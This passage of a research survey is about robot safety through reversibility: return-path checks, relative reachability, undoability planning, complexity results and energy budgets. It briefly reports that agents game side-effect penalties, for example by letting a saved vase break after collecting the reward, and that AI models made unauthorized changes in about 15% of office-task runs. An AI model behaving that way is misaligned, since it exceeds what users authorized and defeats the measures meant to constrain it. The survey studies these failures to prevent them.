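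On the two real robots, a fixed arm and a wheeled robot with two arms, the agent worked within limits it could not change. The robot moved only while an operator had it enabled. The control software refused any command that would break joint or workspace limits or make the robot hit itself, and reported to the agent which limit was the problem. Many accidents involving other objects were still possible.

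| Mistake | What happened | Operator's part | What the agent changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turned the wheeled robot on the spot | Its rear pushed a cabinet | none reported | Checks the area the base will sweep before every move |
| Lifted a bucket while squatting | A wrist overloaded and the robot stopped | Told the agent to stand up first | Keeps this as a rule |
| Chose an unusual arm posture | The elbow hit a camera | none reported | Uses only natural postures, well clear of the cameras |
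| Picked up a cup too low and too hard | It pinched the cube inside and carried both | none reported | Grips cups higher and more gently |
| Lifted a jammed peg with the gripper closed | It dragged the board along | Taped the board to the table | Asked for the tape |
| Reached sideways for a block | The hand swept a tower of blocks | Reset the blocks | none reported |

Huang and colleagues mention no broken parts. The camera collision had the most lasting effect. The agent worked out one camera's new position by comparing images from before and after the bump. Another camera had moved too far to correct, so the agent did without it for the rest of the session.

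The robot most clearly needed the operator for the wrist overload, because the operator came up with the rule about standing up. The agent deserves credit for keeping the rule, but a robot alone in a building would have had to find the solution itself. The operator also reset scenes between trials, re-armed the robot after controller faults and restarted a gripper. The robot needed the operator even after some successes, because pegs it had pushed into holes with 0.1 mm of clearance were too tight for it to pull out again.

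Written rules can cover situations the robot hasn't met, which is an advantage over learning a value for each state. After one collision with one cabinet, the agent checked every movement of the base against everything around it. People can also read such a rule and correct it. The agent applied one rule before an accident happened. It refused to pick up a banana because its forearm would have passed about 1 cm from the camera, and asked for the banana to be moved.

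Still, the evidence that the rules work is limited. Huang and colleagues report no second collision with a camera or cabinet, but they describe only a few incidents and didn't run the robots without the rules for comparison.

In a simulated task, a humanoid robot had to carry a hammer over a bar on the floor, and the agent recorded where the robot's feet were before each crossing. When the trailing foot started within 35.5 cm of the bar, the robot crossed safely all 27 times. When it started between 35.5 and 42 cm away, the robot fell in 4 of 13 attempts. The agent then planned its approaches to keep the trailing foot within 35.5 cm of the bar, and in the final test the robot crossed without falling in all 59 recorded episodes.

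This is learning from mistakes at its best, but it also shows how much data the approach needs. Even if the true risk of a fall were 5% on each crossing, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 59 safe crossings in a row. The falls that revealed the boundary did no damage because they happened in simulation.

The closest thing to a physical rollback in the study was how the arm found the surface of a transparent board that its camera measured badly. It closed its gripper and moved down 1.5 mm at a time until a change in the force reading indicated contact. Each step was small enough to undo. This works for surfaces that push back gently, but not for a step down or a lock, where the last small movement causes a large, sudden change.

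### Trying everything

In *Life, uh, Finds a Way*, Baranski and Tani (2024) want an agent that learns by trying and eventually solves every physically solvable problem, without earlier experience and without anyone resetting the scene. They call this hyperadaptability.

Their agent plans a path through intermediate states, called waypoints, and a simple controller tries to get from each one to the next. If the controller fails between two waypoints, the agent avoids plans that include that stretch, or one like it, until it has run out of other options. It then adds waypoints, either close together to explore a region in more detail or further out to cover new ground. There are infinitely many possible plans, but the waypoints gradually fill the space, so the agent eventually tries a plan close enough to any that would work. Baranski and Tani tested a version of this in simulated mazes and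 on harder variants of standard reinforcement learning problems, with good results.

The argument depends on an assumption that they state openly. There must be no "black-hole" states, which the agent can enter but never leave. Formally, if con*(s) is the set of states the agent can reach from s, then

con*(s′) = con*(s) for every s′ in con*(s)

so wherever the agent goes, everything it could reach before is still within reach. This is the ergodicity that Moldovan and Abbeel found physical systems seldom have. Baranski and Tani also assume that the same action always has the same result.

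The first assumption fails in the corridor. Suppose the robot knows nothing about the step or the door and has to get the parcel onto the shelf. It can interact with the box and still return to where it started, but eventually it has to try something else. If it tries the step first, it ends up on the lower floor and never delivers the parcel, even though a two-action plan would have worked. If it is equally likely to try the step or the door first, it fails half the time. No way of ordering its attempts can make the general claim true, because the robot can reach both the lower floor and the storeroom from the start, but once it enters one it can never reach the other.

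A more thorough search makes this problem worse because each failed attempt adds to the risk of getting trapped. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of trapping the robot, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding a trap through 100 failed attempts. An exhaustive search will find every solution only if each failed attempt leaves the solutions within reach.

The robot could do better by first trying the actions it knows it can come back from and leaving the doubtful ones until last. It would then learn everything it could about the box before taking any risk. But it still couldn't tell the step and the door apart by experiment without trying one of them. At that point it needs a model, a camera that can see the lock from outside, or a person to ask.

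## Is an action that can be undone therefore safe?

Trying reversible actions first, and those that may not be reversible last, is a good policy only if the reversible ones do no harm. Gavšin calls them "intrinsically safe". If that is right, a robot can test whether an action is safe by checking whether a return path exists. This test can lead the robot to take a harmful action or to reject one that is harmless or useful.

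### Harm done before the return

An action that can be undone can still cause harm. If a robot drives into a person's shin and then backs up to exactly where it started, the shin still hurts. If a robot parks in front of an exit for a minute and then moves away, the building is unchanged, but someone may have needed the exit during that minute.

If the description of the scene included the bruise, the strike would count as irreversible. A fuller description wouldn't help with the exit, because a reversibility test compares the situations before and after the action, and the harm happens in between. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) measures this kind of harm directly. In its warehouse example, the penalty for blocking people's paths depends on how many robots are carrying large shelves, whether or not they later move out of the way.

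Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, studied this in software agents, programs that use tools such as file editors and databases. An agent changed a file, another writer then added a paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased that paragraph. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, even though the row was lost. Similarly, a cleaning robot that pushes a chair back into place could crush a toy a child has since left there.

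Even a harmless, reversible change can make later work harder. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot had to clear a block out of the way. A planner that considered only the current task put the block in an area that the next task needed, so the robot had to move it again. A planner that also estimated the effort of likely future tasks put the block elsewhere, which took slightly more effort in the first task.

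The test also fails because some actions that can't be undone are safe. A robot vacuum cleaner can't put the dust back, and putting out a fire is just as irreversible but makes the room safer. Gavšin accepts this, so the dispute is mostly about actions that can be undone but are unsafe.

### One more sensor value

Whether an action counts as undone depends on which readings the robot's program compares. Kruusmaa's robot learned to classify pushing as irreversible only after it had proximity readings as well as wheel counts. Adding another kind of reading can also let a robot detect that it has hit someone's shin.

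Say the robot has a wheel counter and a front distance sensor. As in Kruusmaa's experiments, an action counts as undone if the total difference between the readings before and after it is small enough, here at most 0.5. A person stands 8 units away. The robot drives forward 8 units, hits the person's shin with a force of 100 newtons, and drives back 8 units. The person doesn't move. The readings are (0, 8) both before and after, so the total difference is 0 and the blow counts as reversible.

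If the readings also include the hardest push that the bumper has recorded so far, they are (0, 8, 0) before the blow and (0, 8, 100) after it. The total difference is 100, so the same blow now counts as irreversible.

More readings aren't always better once time is taken into account. The robot covers one unit per second, so the round trip takes 16 seconds.

| Readings in the state | Hit the shin and back away | Drive over empty floor and back | Wait one second |
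| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel count and distance | 0, reversible | 0, reversible | 0, reversible |
| The same, plus hardest push so far | 100, irreversible | 0, reversible | 0, reversible |
| The same, plus the time | 116, irreversible | 16, irreversible | 1, irreversible |

With the clock included, even standing still is irreversible. A battery reading has the same effect more slowly.

The middle row still misses some harm. If the robot later hits somebody else with 90 newtons, the highest recorded push stays at 100, so the second blow counts as reversible. The designer has to know a good deal about the harm in advance to choose a reading that works.

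Robots run into this problem in practice. *RedVLA* (2026) describes an arm that tried to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the open drawer below blocked it. The arm hardly moved but pressed with more than 100 newtons, so a record of its position would show almost nothing to undo. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a language model controlling a real arm was told to wipe an object with a wet tissue, and the object was a bare computer memory module. Wiping can ruin a module without moving it. The task was run only once, so the paper gives no failure rate. One task in *LEAF* (2026) is to stack four similar-looking storage boxes, including an empty carton that collapses under load. Once the carton is crushed, lifting the other boxes off does not restore it.

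Gavšin writes that no action is absolutely reversible in practice, so someone has to decide which changes to ignore. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of software agents that can revise their work, ignores elapsed time because it can't be recovered and doesn't affect the choice of what to roll back. That is reasonable for a program on a server, but whether a battery-powered robot can get home may depend on how much time and charge it has used.

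People who judge reversibility by hand also draw this boundary in different places. Waghmare and Sufi sorted software tools into five classes of reversibility. When a reviewer rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the original class. Some of the differences were about whether to count outsiders noticing a change, and who would have to carry out the recovery. The reviewer co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that the AI had proposed, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy. But the differences do show that whether an action can be undone has no obvious answer until someone specifies what has to be restored and who has to restore it.

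### Reversibility as a fallback

Gavšin responds that reversibility should decide only the cases that no rule covers. A rule against touching people would prevent the blow to the shin before the robot checked whether it could back away, and another rule would permit vacuuming. This works well for every counterexample that a designer can anticipate.

The reversibility check works less well for the memory module. If the designer never thought of wet electronics, no rule applies, and the check passes the wipe because the module is still where it was. This fallback catches an unforeseen danger only if the harm changes something the program already records. Many dangers do, including falls, traps and knocked-over furniture, so the check is worth having, but passing it is weak evidence that an action is safe. A failed check is more useful because the robot can stop and ask someone.

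The other part of the defence is to replace the yes-or-no test with a limit on the time, resources and disruption involved in getting back. Canonaco and colleagues also argue for this, because an action may be reversible in principle but only through a long and disruptive recovery. They suggest that an agent should ask for human approval when it cannot guarantee that recovery will stay within an acceptable limit. This approach solves the problem of the clock, since the program can count time and battery use towards the limit without requiring the robot to restore them.

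The cost of getting back doesn't measure the harm already done, so limiting that cost doesn't solve the problem of a robot hitting someone's shin. Backing away from the injured person takes one short move, so a cost limit would allow the blow more readily than a harmless trip around a large table. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat severity separately, and a robot needs to do the same.

### Counting lost options

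Relative reachability replaces the question of whether the robot can get back with a count of what it can no longer reach. Krakovna and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a penalty for side effects, meaning disruption that the task doesn't require. It compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

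The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, as defined earlier. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents gained options from cancelling out lost ones. At each step, the robot receives its task reward minus β times d, where the designer chooses β.

The corridor has ten states, including the copies of L, R and G with the box at the wall. Take the robot waiting on its charger at S as the baseline. From there it can reach all ten states. After pushing the box it can reach only five (P, H and the three copies), so the penalty is (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. A penalty based only on whether the robot can return to S gives a different picture:

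| Action | States still within reach | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the way back to S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive up to the box | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Go through the door | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Roll down the step | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The return-path penalty is the same for the last three actions, while the relative reachability penalty is much smaller for the push than for the other two. This difference affected what programs learned in the small grid world where a robot can push a box either into a corner or to the side. Programs with the relative reachability penalty learned to push the box to the side, while those with the return-path penalty pushed it into the corner, whichever baseline Krakovna and colleagues used.

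Another version accounts for delay by multiplying reachability by a factor such as 0.99 for every step, so a state ten steps away counts as about 0.90. A reversible action then receives a small penalty if reversing it is slow.

However, the corridor also shows that counting options can misjudge safety. The step leads to a charger but gets the highest penalty, above even the door, which leads to a locked room with no charger. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily, perhaps based on human feedback. That could correct the order, but someone would again have to specify what matters.

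### Choosing the baseline

The penalty also depends on the baseline that the robot's effects are compared with. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines, and each can encourage a different kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | Compared with | Example of bad behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | the scene when the robot began | takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner eating it |
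| Inaction | the scene if the robot had done nothing since the start | saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | the scene if the robot had done nothing in place of its last action | leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase |

In the first case, eating the sushi is an irreversible change that the robot didn't cause, but the penalty rewards the robot for preventing it. In the second, the vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, which the robot can reduce by letting the vase break after all.

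The stepwise baseline avoided both problems in the 2018 experiments, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a problem with it. A robot has to leave a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline of doing nothing already includes the broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door.

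Because the stepwise baseline penalizes each loss only once, a needless push of the box in the corridor oddly adds nothing to the robot's total penalty. If the robot goes straight through the door and puts the parcel on the shelf, the penalty is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If it pushes the box first, the penalties are 0.5 for the push, 0.3 for the door, which now reduces its reachable states only from five to two, and 0.1 for the shelf, again totaling 0.9. The push removes only options that the robot would lose anyway by locking itself in, but the box may still inconvenience people who use the corridor. The formula misses this because it counts the robot's options, which are only a rough proxy for other people's.

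Two of the three baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. If that crash is the baseline, almost any behaviour looks good. The designer could instead use a known safe policy as the baseline, much as SOOPER uses a cautious driver, but would have to create that policy first.

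### Tests beyond the first grid worlds

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave a program extra reward for staying able to do randomly chosen future tasks in the same surroundings. With a suitable baseline and no chance events, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They compared the future-task reward with a reward for being able to return to the start. The table gives the average number of side effects per run.

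| Extra reward | Vase in the way | Box in the way | Coins among two boxes | Coins among three boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network estimate | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The clearest evidence against using a return path to measure side effects comes from a test in four worlds. In three of them, rewarding the ability to return worked no better than adding no reward, because doing the task made it impossible to get back to the start (collected coins disappear, for example). Once the program had lost that reward, it had no incentive to avoid further damage. The future-task reward worked much better. However, its exact calculation failed on a puzzle with only three boxes, and the program still caused about one side effect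 per run there when a neural network replaced that calculation.

Relative reachability scales badly for a similar reason. It needs a value for every pair of states, so the corridor's ten states need 100 values, and a world with a billion states needs 10¹⁸.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, avoided this by penalizing changes in the program's ability to pursue one other goal. A neural network generated that goal from random exploration. They tested the penalty in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds with billions of states where patterns of living cells grow and die. In these tests, side effects are disturbances to green cells, which the task reward ignores.

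In the one task where new cells appeared at random, the penalized program earned 111% of the reward of an unpenalized program and caused 39% as many side effects. In an easier task without such cells, it caused 28% as many and again earned more reward. The penalty helped less in the other two tasks. It removed only a quarter of the side effects in one, and in the other it removed 37% but also lowered the reward. When Turner and colleagues made the penalty strong enough, the program stopped moving.

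So the approach can work in a fairly complicated world, but these results come from simulated grids and are weak evidence about a robot that learns on the job. The program trained for 1.1 million steps before the penalty for side effects began. Turner and colleagues warn that it can still make serious mistakes during training, and a robot learning on the job would make those mistakes in a real building.

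More recent methods can learn from camera images which changes are irreversible. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a network on recorded runs to estimate how many steps lead from one situation to another. Falling through thin ice takes one step, but no recorded run gets out again, so the network estimates a very long way back without anyone having labelled the fall as a failure. A planner using these estimates had the highest average success rate across nine simulated tasks. However, the planner counts only the time to its goal, so breaking a vase carries no penalty unless the vase is needed for that goal.

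Lindner and colleagues argue that any such penalty still needs some notion of value, because changes can be good or neutral as well as bad. That notion can come from the people affected. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a robot learns which side effects to avoid by asking for different kinds of feedback in different situations. This worked well in four simulated settings. A notion of value can also come from an explicit limit on what the user has authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used such a limit to test 11 leading AI models on 201 office tasks. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the requested goal.

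## What it costs to find a way back before acting

A robot that must have a return path before it acts needs computing time to find one, which a faster computer can reduce. Keeping the path open also uses up battery charge and rules out some otherwise good plans, and a faster computer doesn't help with either.

### From millions of pairs to one search

A robot that has four possible actions and plans six steps ahead has 4⁶ = 4,096 plans to choose from. If it also tries every six-step return for each plan, it has to check 4,096 × 4,096 pairs, or about 16.8 million. At a millisecond per pair, this takes more than four and a half hours. Adding one step in each direction multiplies the number of pairs by 16, so the robot would have to wait just over three days before acting.

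Most of this work is repetition. If each action moves the robot one square north, south, east or west across an open floor, the 4,096 plans end on only 49 different squares. The way back from a square doesn't depend on how the robot got there, so one search per square is enough. That leaves about 200,000 returns to try, which takes a little over three minutes.

Working backwards from the safe set is much faster:

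1. Mark every state in the safe set.
2. Find the unmarked states from which a single action leads to a marked one, and mark those too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

The marked states are exactly those the robot can return from. On the open floor, 85 squares lie within six moves of a charger, and at most four arrows lead into each, so the search checks at most 340 arrows.

The corridor has only eleven arrows. The safe set starts with S, H, L and the copy of L with the box at the wall. The first round adds N and P, and the second adds nothing. The storeroom states stay unmarked, so a robot about to go through the door can find out with a single lookup that it won't get back. If the search always extends the shortest return path first, it also gives the length of the shortest way back from each state.

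One such search is enough as long as the destination stays the same. But a robot that has to return to the exact state it was in before each action needs a new search every time, because the destination changes.

The bigger limitation, as with reachability analysis, is the number of states. If a room contains 20 objects that can each be in any of ten places, there are 10²⁰ arrangements. A computer that marked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years to mark them all. Gavšin's preparations took up to four hours with just one movable object.

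### Looking up a return prepared in advance

A robot can save time by reusing ways back that a computer worked out before the robot set off. Eiter, Erdem and Faber proposed this in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* (2004) for agents that discover partway through a plan that something has gone wrong. Their example is a shopper who picks up the wrong milk. If she notices before she reaches the cashier, she can put it back, take the right milk and carry on with her list.

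They call A′ a reverse action for A if, whenever A leads from state s to state s′, A′ always leads from s′ back to s. A reverse plan does the same with a sequence of actions. This is stricter than the definition of reversibility that Faber and colleagues later used, which allows a different way back for each state.

Suppose an agent can throw a block, which may land anywhere, or carry it, which always works. Carrying the block back to its original place reverses the throw, wherever the block landed. A reverse plan can also undo several actions together. If the agent throws and carries a block twice, it can put the block back with a single carry.

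Some reversals work only under a condition. In the corridor, driving back out would reverse going through the door if something were holding the door open. Each library entry therefore stores the actions to undo, the reverse plan, and the condition under which the plan works. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2007) also allows conditions on the state before the actions, which matter when an action overwrites something. For example, turning a thermostat down to 17 degrees reverses turning it up to 20 only if it was at 17 before.

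Conditional reversals are less useful before an action than after it. The agent can't see which condition holds until a thrown block has landed, so before the throw it can count on a way back only if the library covers every place the block might land.

Building the library is the slow part. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007) point out in *On Reversing Actions* that this differs from ordinary planning because nobody knows in advance which state the agent will have to get back to. Their 2004 solution gives every fact a duplicate that no action can change. A planner then looks for a sequence of actions after which every fact matches its duplicate again, whatever the starting state was. Such a sequence is a loop, and wherever it is cut, the actions after the cut reverse the ones before it. In a loop of five actions, for example, the last three reverse the first two.

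Using the library is quick. The program works back through the agent's actions, starting with the latest. At each step, it finds an entry whose condition holds, adds the entry's reverse plan and calculates the resulting state. Entries that undo several actions at once complicate this. After actions A, B and C, the program might undo C and then A and B together, or B and C together and then A, and a condition may rule out either option. Even so, Eiter and colleagues proved that the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the size of the library.

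The method had not yet been implemented in 2004, so this result describes how the running time grows but gives no actual times. If the program finds no reversal, that means only that the library doesn't contain one. A robot that treated every such action as irreversible would reject many harmless actions.

### Testing an action in every state at once

A robot that knows its current state can use ordinary planning to check whether it can undo an action. It predicts the result and searches for a plan that leads back. A designer may instead want to know whether the robot can undo the action no matter what state it was in when it acted. This is harder to determine, but the designer needs to do it only once, before the robot starts operating.

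*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) defines an action as undoable if the robot can always return to the state it was in before the action, whichever reachable state that was. An action is universally undoable if this also holds for unreachable states. The two definitions differ because a planner's notation can describe impossible situations. In one bartending problem, the robot can undo putting down a cup by picking it up again. This fails only if the cup was both in the robot's hand and on the table beforehand, which is impossible.

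Their method tests universal undoability. It doesn't go through the states one by one, but gives them all to a contingent planner, which makes branching plans for situations it knows only partly:

1. The planner starts from the moment just after the action. It knows the facts that the action required or changed, but not the others.
2. Each unknown fact has a record of its value before the action, and a tick that means "same as before".
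3. If a later action changes the fact, the tick disappears. It comes back when the fact regains its old value.
4. The planner can look at any unknown fact and choose different actions depending on what it finds.
5. The goal is to restore everything the action required, with every tick in place.

An action can also overwrite a fact regardless of its old value, as the thermostat does. The program then runs a separate test for each possible old value. Ten such yes-or-no facts would require 1,024 tests, one for each combination of old values, but most actions overwrite few facts this way.

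The branching in step 4 is needed to undo actions such as switching off an instrument on a satellite. Switching the instrument on again erases its calibration, so the satellite has to turn towards a calibration target and then back to its original direction, and the turns it needs depend on that direction. The full undo plan had 20 actions and 6 observations across its branches, and took 261 seconds to find.

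For most of their experiments, Daum and colleagues used a more lenient test. An action is "rectifiable" if the robot can reach a state in which everything that was true before is true again, even if other things are now true too. In planning problems where no action or goal requires a fact to be false, these extra facts can't block any action or goal. But cracking a vase would still count as rectifiable if the planner recorded the crack only as an extra fact.

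The experiments consisted of 48,800 tests across 35 domains from planning competitions, with each test limited to ten minutes and 4 GB of memory. Before the planner ran, every action that a simple one-step check could show to be rectifiable was removed.

| Result | Domains |
| --- | --- |
| The one-step test covered every action | 9 |
| The planner found longer ways back | 4 |
| The planner proved that many actions aren't rectifiable | 17 |
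| The planner added little or nothing | 4 |
| The problem was too large for the planner to read | 1 |

The planner found most undo plans in under a second. When no undo plan existed, all but 1% of its proofs came before the main search began, taking 0.1 or 6.1 seconds on average depending on the method. Checking the states one by one would have been infeasible, because each test had an average of 174 relevant facts that the action didn't involve, and 174 yes-or-no facts have about 10⁵² combinations.

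These results are encouraging for actions that affect only a few things, but Tidybot, the domain that was too large to read, is about a household robot that tidies up. Negative results also need careful interpretation. In one domain, every action could be undone in practice, but many failed the test because it included impossible states.

On a practical problem, managing rented computers in a data centre, the method classified all 35 operations correctly in about 16 seconds in total. An earlier tool took only 3 seconds, but it could wrongly approve an operation and relied on people to supply some of the conditions. The problem was comparatively small, with an average of ten relevant facts per operation.

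### How hard the question is in general

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) showed that checking reversibility is at least as hard as planning. The main step of the proof turns any planning problem into a reversibility check by adding two actions, one that leads from a blank state to the start and one that leads from the goal back to the blank state. The robot can undo the first action only if it can get from the start to the goal. A program that could always judge reversibility quickly could therefore solve every planning problem quickly.

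They also found that looking for a short reverse plan is harder than looking for a short ordinary one. This makes sense, because a reverse plan may have to work from many starting states, while an ordinary plan has to work from only one.

Later work extended these results to actions with uncertain outcomes (Med, Morak and colleagues, *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, 2025) and to whole types of action, such as "load any package into any truck" (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, 2026).

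| Question | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Can the robot undo this action in every state that meets a given condition? | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with uncertain outcomes, if the return only has to be possible | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with uncertain outcomes, if the return has to be guaranteed | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it undo every action of this type, given a fixed list of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
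| The same for any number of objects and any condition | undecidable |
| Does one reverse plan undo every action of this type in every state? | in PSPACE |

PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method for the hardest ones can take exponential time. EXPTIME-complete problems provably require exponential time in the worst case. EXPSPACE-complete problems can also need exponential memory, and no program can solve an undecidable problem in every case. So a guaranteed return is harder to establish than a possible one, though these are all worst cases and many real actions are much easier to check.

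The strictest requirement, in the last row, surprisingly makes the question easier. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) explains why. Suppose an action changes only things in its precondition, and a single reverse plan has to undo it in every state. That plan can't depend on anything outside the precondition, because it would fail in states where that thing had the wrong value. It can't change anything outside the precondition either, because that would erase the old value. The planner therefore only has to consider what is in the precondition.

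One example is a truck on one-way roads. To find out whether the truck can undo a drive from A to B, the planner needs to consider only the truck's position, however many packages there are. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can always return through C. If no route leads back to A in this simplified model, the drive is irreversible in every state, because leaving out details can only make a return look easier.

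The shortcut has narrow limits. When the truck may enter only empty locations, the same reverse plan works only if C is empty, which has nothing to do with the drive from A to B.

To check whether the push in the corridor can be undone, a planner has to consider only the positions of the robot and the box. It finds no way to get the box back, and this result holds no matter how many other rooms and objects the building contains.

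*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) adapts the shortcut to actions with uncertain outcomes. In one of its examples, a robot airs a room by opening the door and the window. If closing the window can break it only in a draught, the robot has a guaranteed way back. It closes the door first, trying again if necessary, and then closes the window.

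In tests on 1,859 actions from 20 planning domains, each kind of check took less than 0.2 seconds on average. The method classified 1,047 of the actions, or 56%. It found a single policy that guarantees the return for 885 of them and showed that 159 could never be undone. For the other three, a return was possible, but the method couldn't combine the separate policies into one that guarantees it. The checks are fast enough to run on every action before a robot starts work, but the designer would still need another method for the remaining 44%.

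### Energy the robot can't spend

Once the robot knows a way back, it has to make sure it can still use it. Suppose it has 100 units of energy, and the return trip takes 1.5 times as much energy as the outward trip because it is uphill. If the robot uses x units going out, it needs x + 1.5x ≤ 100, so x can be at most 40, leaving 60 for the return.

If a robot has B units and the return takes r times as many units as the outward trip, it can use at most B / (1 + r) on the way out. With 100 units and r = 1.5, that limit is 40. If the robot also needs 20 units for its work at the far end, only 80 remain for travel, and the limit falls to 32.

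A robot that didn't have to come back could go 2.5 times as far, and on open ground it could choose among destinations in an area more than six times as large. Better planning can't recover this lost range, but a second charger can. If there is one 70 units from the start, the robot can go past the 40-unit mark, because from there it needs only 30 more units to reach the charger. Past that mark, however, it can no longer get home if the second charger is broken or in use.

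The estimate of how much the return trip will use also matters. If the return uses 1.8 times as much as the outward trip, a robot that has spent 40 units needs 72 to get back. With only 60 left, it stops a sixth of the way short. To be safe up to a factor of 1.8, it needed to turn round after about 36 units. Allowing for a fairly large error in the model therefore reduces the outward range by only a tenth here.

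Energy use is the easiest of these demands to calculate. While a robot may still have to back out of an aisle, other robots also can't park there.

### How often to check

The most cautious robot checks for a return path before every step. If it already has a table of marked states, each check is a single lookup, so there is little reason to check less often. If it has to search each time and a search takes ten seconds, it stands still for nearly seven minutes during a 40-step trip.

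Checking for a way back only at checkpoints saves time, but conditions can get worse between them. Suppose a robot starts with 100 units of energy and checks every ten steps. Each step normally uses one unit going out and 1.5 coming back. After 30 steps, the robot has 70 units left and needs 45 to get home, so it carries on. Then the ground turns soft, and each step uses two units going out and three coming back. At the next checkpoint, the robot has 50 units left and needs 75. It could have got home if it had turned round after no more than five steps on the soft ground.

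Checkpoints at fixed distances are therefore a poor choice. The robot can instead work out how long it can safely go without checking. Its margin is the energy it has left minus the energy it needs for the return. If soft ground is the worst it can meet, each step reduces the margin by at most five units, so a margin of 25 is enough for five steps. On ground that stays firm, the checks would go like this:

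| Steps taken | Energy left | Needed for the return | Margin | Steps until the next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| 35 | 65 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 37 | 63 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 38 | 62 | 57 | 5 | 1 |
| 39 | 61 | 58.5 | 2.5 | turn back |

The robot needs seven checks instead of 40 and loses only one step of range. The method requires knowing the most that a single step can reduce the robot's ability to return. Such a limit is reasonable to assume for a battery, but a self-locking door has none, because one step can remove the whole return path.

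For doors, checking at commit points makes more sense. A designer could use the tests described above to sort the robot's actions in advance. Without searching further, the robot could then take the actions it can always undo, check the stored condition for those it can undo only sometimes, and stop before those it can never undo. This needs the least computing while the robot runs, but wear can make the sorting out of date. The battery is also easy to overlook, because the robot may be able to undo each move along a corridor while gradually losing the energy to undo them all.

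A sensible robot would therefore use both, with a lookup before each action and an energy check whenever the margin requires one.

The agent also has to check whether its last action worked, because noticing a failure late makes the return longer. In another block example from Eiter and colleagues, the agent plans three throws to stack block a on b and b on c. The first throw misses and a lands on the table, but the agent notices only after the second throw has put b on c as planned. Its library gives a return of two carries, and the agent then starts the three throws again. If it had noticed at once, one carry would have been enough.

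Going back is worse here than continuing from the current state. When the agent notices the mistake, b is already on c, so it only needs one carry to put a on b. Eiter and colleagues list replanning and adding corrective actions as alternatives, but their method tries going back first. In this case, that takes five actions, including three throws that could miss again.

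## Tasks with steps that cannot be undone

A robot that saws through a board can't make it whole again. Glue sets, and poured milk mixes with what is already in the bowl. Once a person has taken a cup from the robot's hand, the robot gets it back only if that person agrees. A rule that requires a return path before every action forbids sawing, gluing, pouring and handing over the cup, just as it kept the corridor robot from delivering its parcel.

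When a task includes a step that cannot be undone, the robot can leave that step until late in the plan, first run tests it can undo, or rehearse on a spare part. Otherwise, the designer can write a rule that allows the step, or a person can approve it. All of these options have drawbacks, so it makes sense to check first whether the step really is irreversible.

### Steps that only look irreversible

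Most commercial robot controllers let a user step backwards through a program. But as *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014) points out, these controllers only reverse the order of the commands and don't replace each command with its opposite. "Release the part, move away" becomes "move away, release the part". To undo those steps, the robot needs to move back and grip the part. The paper proposed controllers that reverse properly after an error and then try again, in the hope that the error doesn't recur.

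Even proper reversal isn't enough for a push, so the method that Yildirim and colleagues used to put back a pushed cube works from the results of the push instead of its movements:

1. From three demonstrations, the program works out which conditions the push needs, which it makes true and which it makes false.
2. It turns these into a target for the reversal. Everything the push needed or made false must be true again, and everything it made true must be false. For the cube, this gives four conditions: the cube is at its starting point, it is not at the goal, the gripper is near it, and the gripper is open.
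3. A planner looks for a sequence of ready-made actions that meets as many conditions as possible. Picking up the cube and placing it met three of the four, but left the cube too far from its starting point.
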